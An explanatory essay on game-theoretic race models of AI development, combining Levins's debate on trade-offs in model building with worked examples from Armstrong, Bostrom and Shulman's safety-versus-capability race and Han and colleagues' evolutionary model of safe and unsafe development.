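# Simple models and realistic detail in the study of AI races and AI governance

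## What a race model is and what every model gives up

A race model is a mathematical model in which rivals gain by finishing a technology first and can speed up by taking more risk. Researchers in AI governance, the field that studies the laws, agreements and company policies around artificial intelligence, use race models to ask whether competing AI developers will cut corners on safety, whether having more rivals makes this worse, and what a fine or a treaty would change.

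A typical race model has only a handful of quantities and leaves out chips, lawsuits, staff turnover and elections. Its builder omits these deliberately so that the model has an exact solution, which covers many possible races rather than one. However, the result may apply only loosely to a particular law, company or agreement. Ecologists and philosophers of science have argued about this trade-off since the 1960s, mostly with animal populations in mind, and much of their argument carries over to AI.

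### Two laboratories and one choice

In a simple race model, two laboratories, A and B, are building the same kind of AI system. Each chooses once whether to work carefully or hurry, without seeing the other's choice. The laboratory that finishes first gets a prize worth 100, and the other gets nothing. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one hurries, it has an 80% chance. A carefully built system is safe, but a winning system built in a hurry has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would destroy the prize. These numbers are invented and only illustrate how the model works.

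| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 50, 50 | 20, 64 |
| **A hurries** | 64, 20 | 40, 40 |

The laboratories are the players, the parties whose choices the model covers. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. A payoff is how good the outcome is for that player on average, weighted by probability. For example, when A hurries and B does not, A wins with probability 0.8 and avoids disaster with probability 0.8, so its payoff is 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64.

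If B takes care, A gets 50 from care and 64 from haste. If B hurries, A gets 20 from care and 40 from haste. Haste is better for A either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both hurry and each gets 40. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for the players, and here each would have got 50 if both had taken care.

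The result depends on the speed–safety trade-off, the assumption that effort or time spent on safety slows a developer down. The example includes this trade-off by giving a hurrying laboratory an 80% chance of beating a careful one. If that chance were only 50%, hurrying would bring no advantage, and both laboratories would take care at any risk above zero.

Replacing the numbers with letters shows how general the result is. Let $p$ be the chance that a hurrying laboratory beats a careful one, and $r$ the chance that a winner who hurried causes a disaster. Against a careful rival, hurrying is the better choice when $p(1-r) > \tfrac{1}{2}$. Against a hurrying rival, it is the better choice when $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-r) > 1-p$. If $p$ is 0.8, the first inequality holds for risks below 37.5% and the second for risks below 60%. Both laboratories therefore hurry when the risk is below 37.5% and take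 care when it is above 60%. Between those values, each laboratory does what it expects the other to do, so there are two equilibria, one in which both hurry and one in which both take care. The mathematics alone does not determine which one occurs.

The target of a model is the real situation the modeller wants to learn about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes it as the selected part or aspect of the world that the model represents. One table can have several targets. A researcher might use the table above to represent two named companies in a given year, or rivalry between AI developers in general, and it could be hopeless for the first purpose and decent for the second.

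### From patents to disasters

Economists built race models long before anyone applied them to AI. Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) describes firms racing for a patent. Each firm makes one investment at the start, a larger investment gives a higher chance of success each month, and the first firm to succeed gets the whole reward. Loury found that for any fixed number of firms, each invests more than would be best for society, because no firm takes into account that the others are doing the same work. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz found conditions under which competition makes research faster than a social planner would choose. In the mid-1980s, Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled a race in which two firms advance towards a finishing line and each knows how far the other has come. A firm that falls far enough behind stops trying.

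In patent race models, haste costs money. A firm that hurries spends more than it needs to, and the losers' spending is wasted, but the invention is as good as it would have been a year later, and customers may even gain from getting it early. AI race models add a disaster that haste makes more likely, which changes the incentives in two ways. First, the winner may end up with nothing, so even a selfish laboratory has a reason to slow down. Second, a laboratory has a stake in how its rival behaves after winning or losing. If the disaster hurts everyone, the loser would much rather lose to a careful winner than to a reckless one, whereas the loser of a patent race does not care how the winner won.

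### Three ways of leaving reality out

The two-laboratory table departs from reality in very different ways, and a critic who calls it "unrealistic" without distinguishing them will often object to the wrong one.

Abstraction means leaving a feature of the real situation out of the model without saying anything false about it. For example, the table leaves out the countries in which the laboratories operate, but this does not imply that they operate nowhere or in the same place. A reader who knows the countries can add that information without contradicting the model.

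Idealisation is assuming something known to be false to isolate a cause or simplify a problem. The example assumes that the two laboratories are identical, though no two real companies are. Because neither laboratory is more reckless or desperate than the other, any haste in the result must come from the competition itself. Philosophers often call such assumptions Galilean, after Galileo's practice of studying motion as if surfaces had no friction.

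A tractability assumption is an idealisation made only so that the mathematics can be solved. In Loury's patent race, for example, a firm's chance of success per month depends on its original investment and never changes, so a firm that has worked for ten years is no nearer to the invention than one that began this morning. This assumption spares the modeller from keeping track of history, which would make the equations much harder, but it does not isolate anything of interest. Harris and Vickers dropped it, solved the harder equations, and found that the laggard gives up, which cannot happen in Loury's model because no firm can be behind. This fits a general claim in Hindriks (2005). *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions* argues that economics has made much of its progress by finding ways to relax tractability assumptions.

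The wording of an assumption does not always show what kind it is. Hindriks (2006), in *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology*, separates the statement that some factor is absent or has no effect from the modeller's reason for making it. A modeller may assume identical laboratories to isolate the effect of competition, or only to halve the number of equations. A critic who drops an isolating assumption is asking a new question, whereas one who drops a tractability assumption is asking the old question again and should get the same answer. If the answer changes, the original result depended on a mathematical simplification, although the modeller had attributed it to the world.

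The modeller also puts forward some assumptions as true. Fuller (2025) calls these substantial assumptions and distinguishes them from the two unrealistic kinds, Galilean and tractability assumptions. In a race model, the main substantial assumption is the speed–safety trade-off. Unlike the other kinds, it is meant to be true, so the useful response to it is evidence on whether care slows developers down, rather than the objection that it is a simplification.

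### Levins on why a complete model would be useless

In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins gave the standard explanation of why models leave things out. Biologists of his day wanted to study populations that differ in genes and age, live among other species, and evolve while their surroundings change. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) says that a faithful one-to-one model of all this might take a hundred simultaneous partial differential equations with time lags. Biologists would have to measure hundreds of parameters (the fixed numbers in the equations), some of them only vaguely defined and many needing a lifetime's work each. The equations would have no solution on paper and would exceed the capacity of even a good computer. Even if someone did solve them, the answer would be made up of quotients of sums of products that "would have no meaning for us".

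The complaint about computers is weaker now, since a modern machine can simulate far larger systems than any machine could in 1966. The other two have held up better, and the one about measurement is more serious for AI than it was for ecology. A fishery biologist can count fish, but a modeller of AI competition needs the chance that a given shortcut leads to a catastrophe, which can't be estimated from past frequency because no catastrophe on the scale these models concern has happened. The philosopher James Justus makes the remaining complaint about highly detailed models in general, arguing that a model too complicated to handle is usually too complicated to understand.

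Whether a simplification is legitimate depends partly on what the modeller wants to know. Levins gives the example of the founders of population genetics, J. B. S. Haldane, Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, who all assumed a constant environment although they knew that environments vary. They wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolutionary change. A selection pressure that varies between 0.001 and 0.01 has an effect somewhere between those of the two constant pressures, so including the variation would have complicated their models without adding insight. The same assumption was useless to later biologists who asked about variable environments.

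Ideally a model would be general (applicable to many situations), realistic and precise. Levins held that no model can maximize all three at once, and that biologists had settled into three strategies, each of which sacrifices one of these qualities. All three strategies have counterparts in work on AI.

Many fishery biologists gave up generality by studying only the short-term behaviour of one organism. They measured the few parameters that mattered, solved the equations by computer and got predictions they could check. The counterpart is a simulation of a few named AI companies over the next few years, with figures for their computing power, staff and spending. It does not cover a race between governments or companies that do not yet exist. The strategy worked for fish partly because the biologists' measurements were fairly accurate, whereas a simulation of AI companies will mix measured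 spending with guessed risks and report both with the same precision.

*Giving up realism.* Physicists who moved into biology wrote down general equations that were plainly false, such as predator–prey systems in which a species' own density never slows its growth, and drew exact results from them. Game-theoretic race models with identical laboratories and exact formulas, including the two-laboratory table, take the same approach. According to Levins, these physicists hoped that their errors would cancel, that small departures from realism would cause only small errors in the conclusions, and that nature's departures from the theory would suggest where to complicate it. The second hope is doubtful for games. In the two-laboratory example, when $p$ is 0.8 and the disaster risk is 37%, the only equilibrium is for both laboratories to hurry. At 38%, there is also an equilibrium in which neither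 hurries. An error of one percentage point in the disaster risk, which nobody can measure, can therefore change the model's conclusion about whether an agreement not to hurry would be stable.

*Giving up precision.* Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur preferred to assume only that one quantity rises or falls with another, without committing to a formula. They also preferred similarly general conclusions, such as that a quantity is larger in one situation than in another. Someone modeling an AI race this way might assume only that haste raises both the chance of winning and the chance of disaster, then work out whether a heavier penalty for disasters leads to more or less haste. The model would give the direction of the change but not its size. Levins admitted that even these flexible models contain artificial assumptions, and he proposed to check them by looking for "robust theorems,"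 results that hold in several models with different simplifications.

### Is the trade-off real?

For a quarter of a century, biologists cited the three strategies more often than they disputed them. Then, in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober (1993) asked whether generality, realism and precision conflict at all. They called one model more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more independent variables known to have an effect. They tied precision to whether a model yields definite numerical predictions once the modeller has put numbers in. Their counterexample compares a population that grows without limit, $dN/dt = rN$, with one whose growth also depends on crowding, $dN/dt = rN + aN^2$, where $N$ is the size of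 the population and $r$ its growth rate. The second equation contains the first as the case $a = 0$, so it covers everything the first covers and more. It also takes account of one more factor, and with numbers in place its predictions are just as definite. The second model is therefore more general and more realistic than the first, and no less precise.

The same move works on the model of the two laboratories. It can be extended with a head start that adds some amount to A's chance of winning. If that amount is zero, the new model is identical to the old one. With other amounts, it covers races that have a leader, and it determines the payoffs as precisely as before. On Orzack and Sober's definitions, the new model improves on the old one without losing anything.

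Levins replied in the same issue of the journal, mainly arguing that Orzack and Sober had refuted something he never claimed. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) holds that a modeller cannot maximise generality, realism and precision together, but may still be able to improve all three at once. He asks the reader to picture every available model as a point on a graph of generality against realism. A poor model lies near the origin, and almost any sensible change improves it on both counts. As models improve, they approach a boundary where joint gains shrink, and on the boundary more of one means less of the other. If extra terms always improved everything, Levins asks, "why would anyone ever stop adding terms?" Orzack and Sober's example shows a model some way inside the boundary moving outward.

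He also argued that a term takes work to include even if its coefficient is zero, and that the absence of competition is not a special kind of competition. A researcher who adds a term for crowding has to look for crowding, measure it and perhaps run experiments to exclude it. The second point applies to head starts in a race. In Harris and Vickers's model, a lead can decide whether the other firm competes at all, so a race without a leader is a different situation from a race with one, and calling it a race with a lead of zero hides the difference.

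Levins's third answer was about realism. Adding variables is one way to make a model more realistic, and he lists several others with different drawbacks. The table applies his list to race models.

| Change meant to add realism | Example in a race model | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add variables that affect one another | Public trust, which accidents lower and which affects funding | Unclear | Unclear |
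| Add a link between variables already present | A hurrying laboratory's published results also speed up its careful rival | Falls | Unclear |
| Relax a simplifying assumption such as symmetry | Laboratories that differ in skill | Rises | Falls |
| Restrict the situations to which the model applies | Only the last months before a release | Falls | Rises |

Extra detail can even make a model less realistic. Levins points out that a model in which plants need "nutrients" is general and true. A model that lists only zinc and magnesium is worse, because it wrongly implies that plants don't need nitrogen. An AI modeller who replaces "resources" with "chips and engineers" takes the same risk, because the list leaves out electricity, which the word "resources" covers.

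Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, argues that Levins's trade-off arises when people with limited abilities model complex systems, and that Orzack and Sober's examples miss it because they concern the formal properties of equations. Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of model building in population genetics*, extends the defence of Levins from ecology to evolutionary genetics, which is some reason to think that the trade-off is not specific to one science. Because the trade-off depends on human limits, better data and faster computers should ease it, and a critic may fairly ask whether a compromise made ten years ago is still necessary.

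Matthewson and Weisberg (2009), in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, sort trade-offs between modeling virtues by strength. In a strict trade-off, any gain in one virtue reduces the other. A weaker kind only prevents both from increasing together. The weakest, which they name after Levins, only prevents both from reaching their maximum. They find that some trade-offs between precision and generality are real. Narrowing a parameter's range excludes possible targets, however much computing power is available. In the example, a model that puts $p$ somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9 covers every race in that range, while one that sets $p$ at exactly 0.8 covers far fewer.

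Orzack and Sober were right that a gain in realism does not always reduce a model's generality or precision. But one model can have only so much of all three, mostly because of limits on what people can measure, solve and understand. The one strict trade-off is that exact numbers narrow the range of situations a model covers. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* (Rice, 2025) describes a related trade-off that varies from case to case and is not a strict limit. Models that scientists can build from the available data and test against it tend to apply less widely.

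A modeller cannot reject a request for more detail in a race model just by citing Levins, because the field is young and probably has many models well inside the boundary, where adding a feature means giving up little. But a more detailed model is not necessarily better. Levins observed in 1993 that the very large models of ecosystems, epidemics and the world economy had not predicted noticeably more precisely than simple ones, partly because added complexity often makes the outcome more sensitive to each uncertain number.

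Levins's own remedy was to keep several models of the same thing. Weisberg (2006), in *Forty years of 'the strategy'*, reads the whole 1966 article as a justification for using many idealised models side by side. The case for this remedy needs more support than it usually gets. *The “Structure” of the “Strategy”*, a later article on Matthewson and Weisberg's result, contains the objection that a trade-off between generality and precision cannot support one of the two arguments Levins gave for using several models.

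### Four questions to ask of a model

If the amount of realism a model needs depends on the question, it helps to settle the question before judging the model. Researchers use race models to study four kinds of question, each of which needs more realism than the one before.

A simple model can show that an outcome is possible. The two-laboratory table, for example, shows that two laboratories that both dislike disasters could still race towards one. A claim of possibility needs only one coherent case whose assumptions are not absurd, and false details do no harm as long as the result does not depend on them. Levins remarks that the first models used to show that a common-sense expectation need not hold are usually quite simple. The best-known example in social science is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, in which households with only a mild preference for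 similar neighbours end up sharply separated. *What are General Models About*, a paper in the philosophy of science, contrasts it with the logistic growth model of ecology. Scientists value the growth model because it explains and predicts the size of many actual populations. They value Schelling's model for other reasons, and no one would use it to predict where people will live in a particular city.

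*Which way does a change push?* A technique that cuts the disaster risk of a hasty system from 50% to 20% can raise or lower the overall chance of disaster. In the example, a risk of 50% lies in the middle range, where both laboratories may be taking care. At 20% that equilibrium no longer exists, and both hurry. The overall chance of disaster therefore rises from zero to 20% if they were careful before, and falls from 50% to 20% if they were already hurrying. To get the direction right, the modeller must include every important channel through which the change acts, here both the safer technology and the laboratories' response to it, and must know something about where the laboratories started. The sizes of the effects can stay vague if they all push the same way. If they push in opposite directions, the modeller needs to know their sizes too.

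Working out how large a policy's effect will be requires measured parameters as well as the right channels. Suppose a government fines the laboratory whose system causes a disaster. In the example, with the risk at 20%, a fine above 200, or twice the value of the prize, makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. That figure assumes that the probability $p$ of a hurrying laboratory beating a careful one is 80%. At 70% a fine above 100 is enough, and at 90% the fine must exceed 300. The direction of the effect is the same in all three cases, since a heavier fine never makes haste more attractive, but the fine needed triples over a range of $p$ that no one could narrow with present evidence. The size of the effect also depends on facts that don't matter for its direction, such as whether a company could pay twice the value of the prize after a disaster has destroyed the prize.

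*What will happen?* A forecast needs all of the above and also everything that the policy does not affect, including how many laboratories there are, which equilibrium they are in, whether a government steps in halfway, and who resigns. For the earlier questions, the modeller could hold these fixed. Levins draws a similar distinction between three uses of a theoretical result. A scientist can claim that a process pushes in a certain direction without predicting the outcome, claim that the outcome follows if nothing else interferes, or apply the result to a particular case. The third use requires a further argument that nothing else interferes strongly enough to change the outcome. For a race between AI companies, that argument would have to cover courts, wars, elections and technical surprises, which a payoff table does not help to assess.

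## Building a baseline model: two worked examples

A baseline model is the simplest version of a model, which researchers solve completely before adding features. To build one, the modeller decides who the players are, what they can choose, and what each combination of choices is worth to each player. The modeller then solves it and works out what the solution means for the real situation. Researchers have extended two baseline models of AI races several times. In one, each team picks a level of safety anywhere between none and complete. In the other, developers choose between safe and unsafe work, and copy whoever is doing better.

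### A race decided by capability minus safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a fixed capability, which represents its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The subtraction is a simple form of the trade-off between speed and safety, since each unit of safety lowers any team's score by one unit.

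The winner's safety is also the probability that its system works. A winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' safety doesn't affect the outcome because they never finish.

These units are easier to picture as time. If complete precautions would delay any team by ten months, a capability lead of 0.2 is a lead of two months, and a team with a safety of 0.4 spends four months on precautions.

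A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working system and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working system, the team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is a number between 0 and 1 that Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which means that a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity does not require hostility. Two companies on excellent terms would have high enmity if the winner took the whole market, and low enmity if coming second were nearly as profitable.

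### How safe the leader can afford to be

Two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's capability exceeds the follower's by $\Delta$, and the leader chooses a safety level of $x$. The follower can still win, but only by cutting its own safety level below $x-\Delta$ to make up for the capability gap.

If the follower overtakes, its payoff is its own chance of success, which is just under $x-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is $(1-e)x$, because the leader succeeds with probability $x$ and the follower values that success at $1-e$. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

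$$x-\Delta > (1-e)x, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad x > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, since its own payoff from winning is $x$. It therefore raises its safety to $\Delta/e$ and stops there, or stops at 1 if $\Delta/e$ is larger than 1:

$$x = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the case in which every team knows every other team's capability. Their reason is again that, at this level of safety, the follower's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk it would have to take.

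With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the formula gives the leader a safety of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The table compares the follower's options when the leader chooses this level of safety, slightly more, or slightly less.

| Leader's safety | Follower's payoff if it lets the leader win | Follower's payoff if it overtakes | Follower's better option |
|---|---|---|---|
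| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Let the leader win |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Overtake |

If enmity rises to 1 and the gap stays at 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The follower now gets nothing from the leader's success, so it would accept almost any risk to win. The leader can be sure of staying ahead only if the follower could not catch up even by dropping all its precautions. If enmity is instead 0.2 or lower, the same two-month lead is enough for complete safety.

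This derivation lets the leader choose first and the follower respond. If both choose at the same moment, other equilibria exist. Suppose that ties go to the more capable team and that enmity is again 0.5. If the leader has a safety of 0.3 and the follower 0.1, their scores are equal. The leader cannot add any safety without losing the race. The follower would get less than 0.1 by overtaking, compared with 0.15 from losing, so it does not change its safety either. Any safety level for the leader between 0.2 and 0.4 can be an equilibrium in this way, and the formula gives the highest, which both teams prefer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams may reach this level by cutting their safety a little at a time in response to one another. If the teams begin with complete precautions, the cutting stops when the leader reaches $\Delta/e$. Teams that began with few precautions could get stuck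 at a higher risk than the formula gives.

To find the average risk over many possible races, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum. When the maximum is 1, their formula for two teams gives an average disaster risk of 67% at an enmity of 1 and 42% at 0.5. A smaller maximum narrows the gap in capability between the teams and raises the risk, which approaches 100% as the gap vanishes. They also solve the model for more than two teams and for teams that know less about one another.

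In this model, disaster is most likely when the teams are close together and strongly mind losing. A leader's level of safety depends on the size of its lead relative to its rival's enmity. Even a well-intentioned leader gains nothing by exceeding that level, because a more reckless team would then win.

### Safe or unsafe work, round after round

The players in Armstrong and colleagues' model calculate exactly how far a rival will go. Real developers may not, and evolutionary game theory drops the assumption that they do. It follows a population of players who try out strategies and copy the ones that work well. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, use it to build a baseline model of a race towards what they call AI supremacy in a "domain X". Later papers have extended this model, and one experiment had people play a race based on it.

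Two developers compete over a number of rounds, $W$. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work has a cost, $c$, that unsafe work avoids. Unsafe work is also faster by a speed factor, $s$, greater than 1. If $s$ is 1.5, a developer who always works unsafely needs 67 rounds to do what a safe developer does in 100.

The developers also sell intermediate products along the way. The market for these is worth $b$ per round, and the two developers share it in proportion to their speed. With probability $d$, someone discovers that a developer worked unsafely in that round, and its product then earns nothing. The payoffs for one round, from the point of view of the developer named on the left, are:

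| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe work** | $\frac{b}{2}-c$ | $(1-d)\frac{b}{s+1}+db-c$ |
| **Unsafe work** | $(1-d)\frac{sb}{s+1}$ | $(1-d^2)\frac{b}{2}$ |

For example, Han and colleagues often set the market at 4, the cost of safety at 1 and the speed factor at 1.5. If unsafe work is never detected, a safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns more in both cases (2.4 and 2). If unsafe work is detected in half of all rounds, it still earns more than safe work against a safe rival (1.2 compared with 1). But safe work now earns more against an unsafe rival (1.8 compared with 1.5), because the safe developer takes the whole market whenever the rival is caught.

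The first developer to finish the last round wins a prize, $B$, on top of its market income. Developers who finish together split the prize. A developer who always works unsafely has a probability $r$ of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and one who works unsafely half the time has half that risk. In the baseline, a disaster ruins only the developer who caused it, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it ruins everyone.

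Han and colleagues allow three strategies. A developer can always work safely, always work unsafely, or be conditionally safe, which means working safely in the first round and then copying the rival's previous move. They leave out every intermediate degree of caution. In a later review, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), Han explains that the group considered only the extremes of safe and unsafe development to make a large problem tractable.

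The population usually has 100 developers, who race one another in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff, $f_A$, with another's, $f_B$, and switches to the other's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}.$$

Here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity, and $\beta$ measures how strongly developers respond to differences in payoff. If the two payoffs are equal, the chance of switching is 50%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value in most of the paper's examples, the chance rises to 73% when the other developer earns 10 more. Developers therefore sometimes copy a worse strategy. Occasionally, one also tries a strategy that nobody else is using. Han and colleagues calculate the share of time the population spends with each strategy in the long run.

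### Two thresholds for a short race

In this model, a race is short when the prize divided by the number of rounds is much larger than the market income per round. With a prize of 10,000 and 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, while the whole market is worth 4 per round. Market income and the cost of safety then barely affect the totals, so we can leave them out of the calculation.

Han and colleagues measure success by average payoff per round. Two safe developers share the prize after $W$ rounds, so each earns $B/2W$ per round. Two unsafe developers share it after only $W/s$ rounds and keep it with probability $1-r$, so each earns $(1-r)sB/2W$. The safe pair does better when

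$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-r)\frac{sB}{2W}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad r > 1-\frac{1}{s}.$$

The collective threshold is the disaster risk above which developers as a group earn more if they all work safely. At a speed factor of 1.5, it is 0.33.

Which strategy spreads by imitation is a separate matter, and it depends on what happens when a safe developer meets an unsafe one. The unsafe developer wins the whole prize and the safe one gets none of it. In a large population, imitation favours a strategy if it earns more than the alternative against a rival who is equally likely to use either. Against one safe and one unsafe rival, a safe developer wins half a prize in total. An unsafe developer wins one and a half prizes, $s$ times as fast, and keeps them with probability $1-r$. Imitation therefore favours safety when

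$$\frac{1}{2} > (1-r)\,s\,\frac{3}{2}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad r > 1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

This imitation threshold is 0.78 at a speed factor of 1.5. The formula contains a 3 because the prize is winner-takes-all, and unsafe developers win three times as many prizes as safe ones. Conditionally safe developers face the same threshold because their one cautious round at the start leaves them permanently behind an unsafe rival, so they lose the prize just as always-safe developers do.

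The two thresholds divide races into three zones. The table shows one risk from each zone, with a speed factor of 1.5. Payoffs are in multiples of $B/W$, the prize per round.

| Disaster risk | Each of two safe developers | Each of two unsafe developers | Unsafe developer against a safe one | Strategy that spreads | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | Unsafe | Innovation |
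| 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Unsafe | Dilemma |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 | Safe | Compliance |

At a risk of 20%, unsafe work spreads and developers are better off for it, so Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone. At 90%, shortcuts are so likely to ruin the developers who take them that safety spreads without any regulation. Between 33% and 78%, in the dilemma zone, unsafe work spreads even though all the developers would earn more if everyone worked safely. Han and colleagues argue that this is the only zone where a short race needs rules that enforce safety.

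In the short race, everyone working unsafely is always an equilibrium, because a single safe developer would win nothing. When the risk is above 67%, everyone working safely is an equilibrium too. The two-laboratory table had a similar range with two equilibria, and nothing in it determined which would occur. In this model, the copying rule selects unsafe work up to a risk of 78% and safe work above that. This result is only as believable as the rule, though, and a handful of AI companies watching one another closely is quite unlike 100 developers who copy one another at random.

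The innovation zone exists because of how the model counts payoffs. Two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones but may lose it in a disaster, so their total winnings are always lower on average. Their payoff is higher at low risks only because Han and colleagues divide the winnings by the number of rounds, and unsafe developers need fewer rounds. Dividing by rounds is reasonable if a developer who finishes early moves on to something equally profitable, or if getting the technology sooner is valuable in itself. If neither is true, the collective threshold falls from 33% to zero and the innovation zone disappears.

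The word "collective" here refers only to developers, who make up the model's entire population. Han and colleagues describe the population's average payoff as social welfare, but customers, bystanders and foreign governments have no payoffs in the model. If a disaster would also harm them, a race can be in the innovation zone and still be bad for society.

### When the finish is far away

In a long race, the prize is so distant that it is worth less per round than the market. With a million rounds, a prize of 10,000 adds only 0.01 per round to a market worth 4. Developers now care about what they can sell today, and the quantities that the short race could ignore decide the outcome. The collective threshold becomes

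$$r > 1-\frac{b-2c}{b(1-d^2)}.$$

This formula no longer includes the speed factor, because two equally fast developers split the market evenly at any speed. With the same market and safety cost as before, the threshold is 50% without detection and 33% when detection happens in half of all rounds.

Conditionally safe developers also do much better. In the short race they lost the whole prize by being one round behind, but in a long race they lose only part of one round's sales and then match an unsafe rival's speed. In Han and colleagues' calculation without detection, imitation favours them over unsafe developers at any risk above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, this reverses the dilemma of the short race, because safety spreads even though developers would earn more if they were all unsafe. At a risk of 40%, for example, two unsafe developers would earn 1.2 each per round, while two safe ones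 earn 1. Han and colleagues conclude that policy in this zone should encourage risk-taking.

Part of this reversed dilemma comes from a questionable entry in the paper's payoff table. A conditionally safe developer with an unsafe rival works unsafely from the second round onwards, so by the model's own definition it should bear almost the full risk of disaster, but the table gives it no risk at all. If it did bear the risk, then without detection imitation would favour conditional safety only above a disaster risk of 50%, the same point at which safety becomes better for the group, and the gap would close. With frequent detection, a gap remains even with this correction. When detection happens in half of all rounds, always-safe developers outperform unsafe ones at any level of disaster risk, even below 33%, where an all-unsafe population would earn more. The entry makes no difference to the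 short race, because the prize far outweighs it.

### How seven quantities become two

The full model of Han and colleagues has seven quantities that describe the race itself: the prize, the number of rounds, the market per round, the cost of safety, the speed factor, the chance of detection and the disaster risk. The short-race thresholds depend only on the speed factor, and a user compares them with the disaster risk. Anyone who knows how much faster unsafe work is, and how likely it is to end in disaster, can therefore place a short race in its zone without knowing the prize or the other four quantities.

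The prize and the number of rounds cancel because they multiply every payoff by the same amount. The market, the cost of safety and the chance of detection only become too small to matter, so leaving them out is an approximation that gets worse as the race gets longer. The table shows how quickly it gets worse, using the complete formulas with a prize of 10,000, no detection, and the same market, safety cost and speed factor as before.

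| Number of rounds | Prize per round | Collective threshold | Imitation threshold for always-safe developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-race formulas | | 0.333 | 0.778 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.338 | 0.775 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.368 | 0.755 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.455 | 0.684 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.499 | 0.637 |

At 100 rounds, the simple formulas are accurate to within half a percentage point, which is far more precise than any measurement of the disaster risk could be. At 10,000 rounds, the formula for the collective threshold is off by 12 percentage points.

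The speed factor and the disaster risk are examples of what Levins, in his 1966 article, calls "sufficient parameters". These are a small set of quantities that together contain most of the important information about a much larger number of lower-level details. One of his examples is fitness in population genetics. The genes in an organism interact in countless ways, but in a model of evolution these interactions matter only through their effect on fitness. A geneticist can therefore predict that a fitter type will spread without knowing whether it digests food better or escapes more predators.

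Levins also warned that many different situations produce the same value of a sufficient parameter, so nobody can work back from the value to the situation. In his work on how species adapt, he found that changing weather, patchy habitats and scarce food all affected a species by making its environment more uncertain. Uncertainty was enough to predict that the species would evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. But someone who knows only that an environment is uncertain can't tell whether the cause is changing weather, patchy habitat or scarce food. Levins concluded that a general model needs subordinate models to explain how the details of a particular case produce the value of the parameter.

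The speed factor in a short race has the same weakness. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. This could be because a careful company assigns a third of its engineers to testing, or because it spends a third of its time waiting for outside auditors. Both companies have the same speed factor and the same thresholds, but training more auditors would help only the second. Similarly, a disaster risk of 50% could mean that the technology often fails, or that courts often shut down companies that neglect safety. The two are the same in the model because the developer loses everything it has earned in either case, even though the failures endanger the public and the shutdowns help protect it.

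Enmity plays this role in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Bova and colleagues extend that model with a windfall clause, a commitment by developers to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. The clause seems to require a more complicated model, with one number for the share pledged and another for how much the developers dislike the causes that receive it. Yet Bova and colleagues show that it affects the leader's choice of safety only by reducing enmity. If the winner pledges a share $\tau$ of its prize, and developers regard the donation as a fraction $w$ as bad as a disaster, the clause multiplies enmity by

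$$\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau w}.$$

The leader in the earlier example had a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. If all developers pledge half the prize, and $w$ is 0.4, enmity falls to 0.31. The leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 36%. Years of diplomacy that lowered enmity to the same level would produce the same numbers, but the two reductions could differ greatly in how long they last. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company that wins an enormous windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its pledge. Whether a court could enforce the pledge is a lower-level fact, which the modeller leaves out by reducing everything to enmity.

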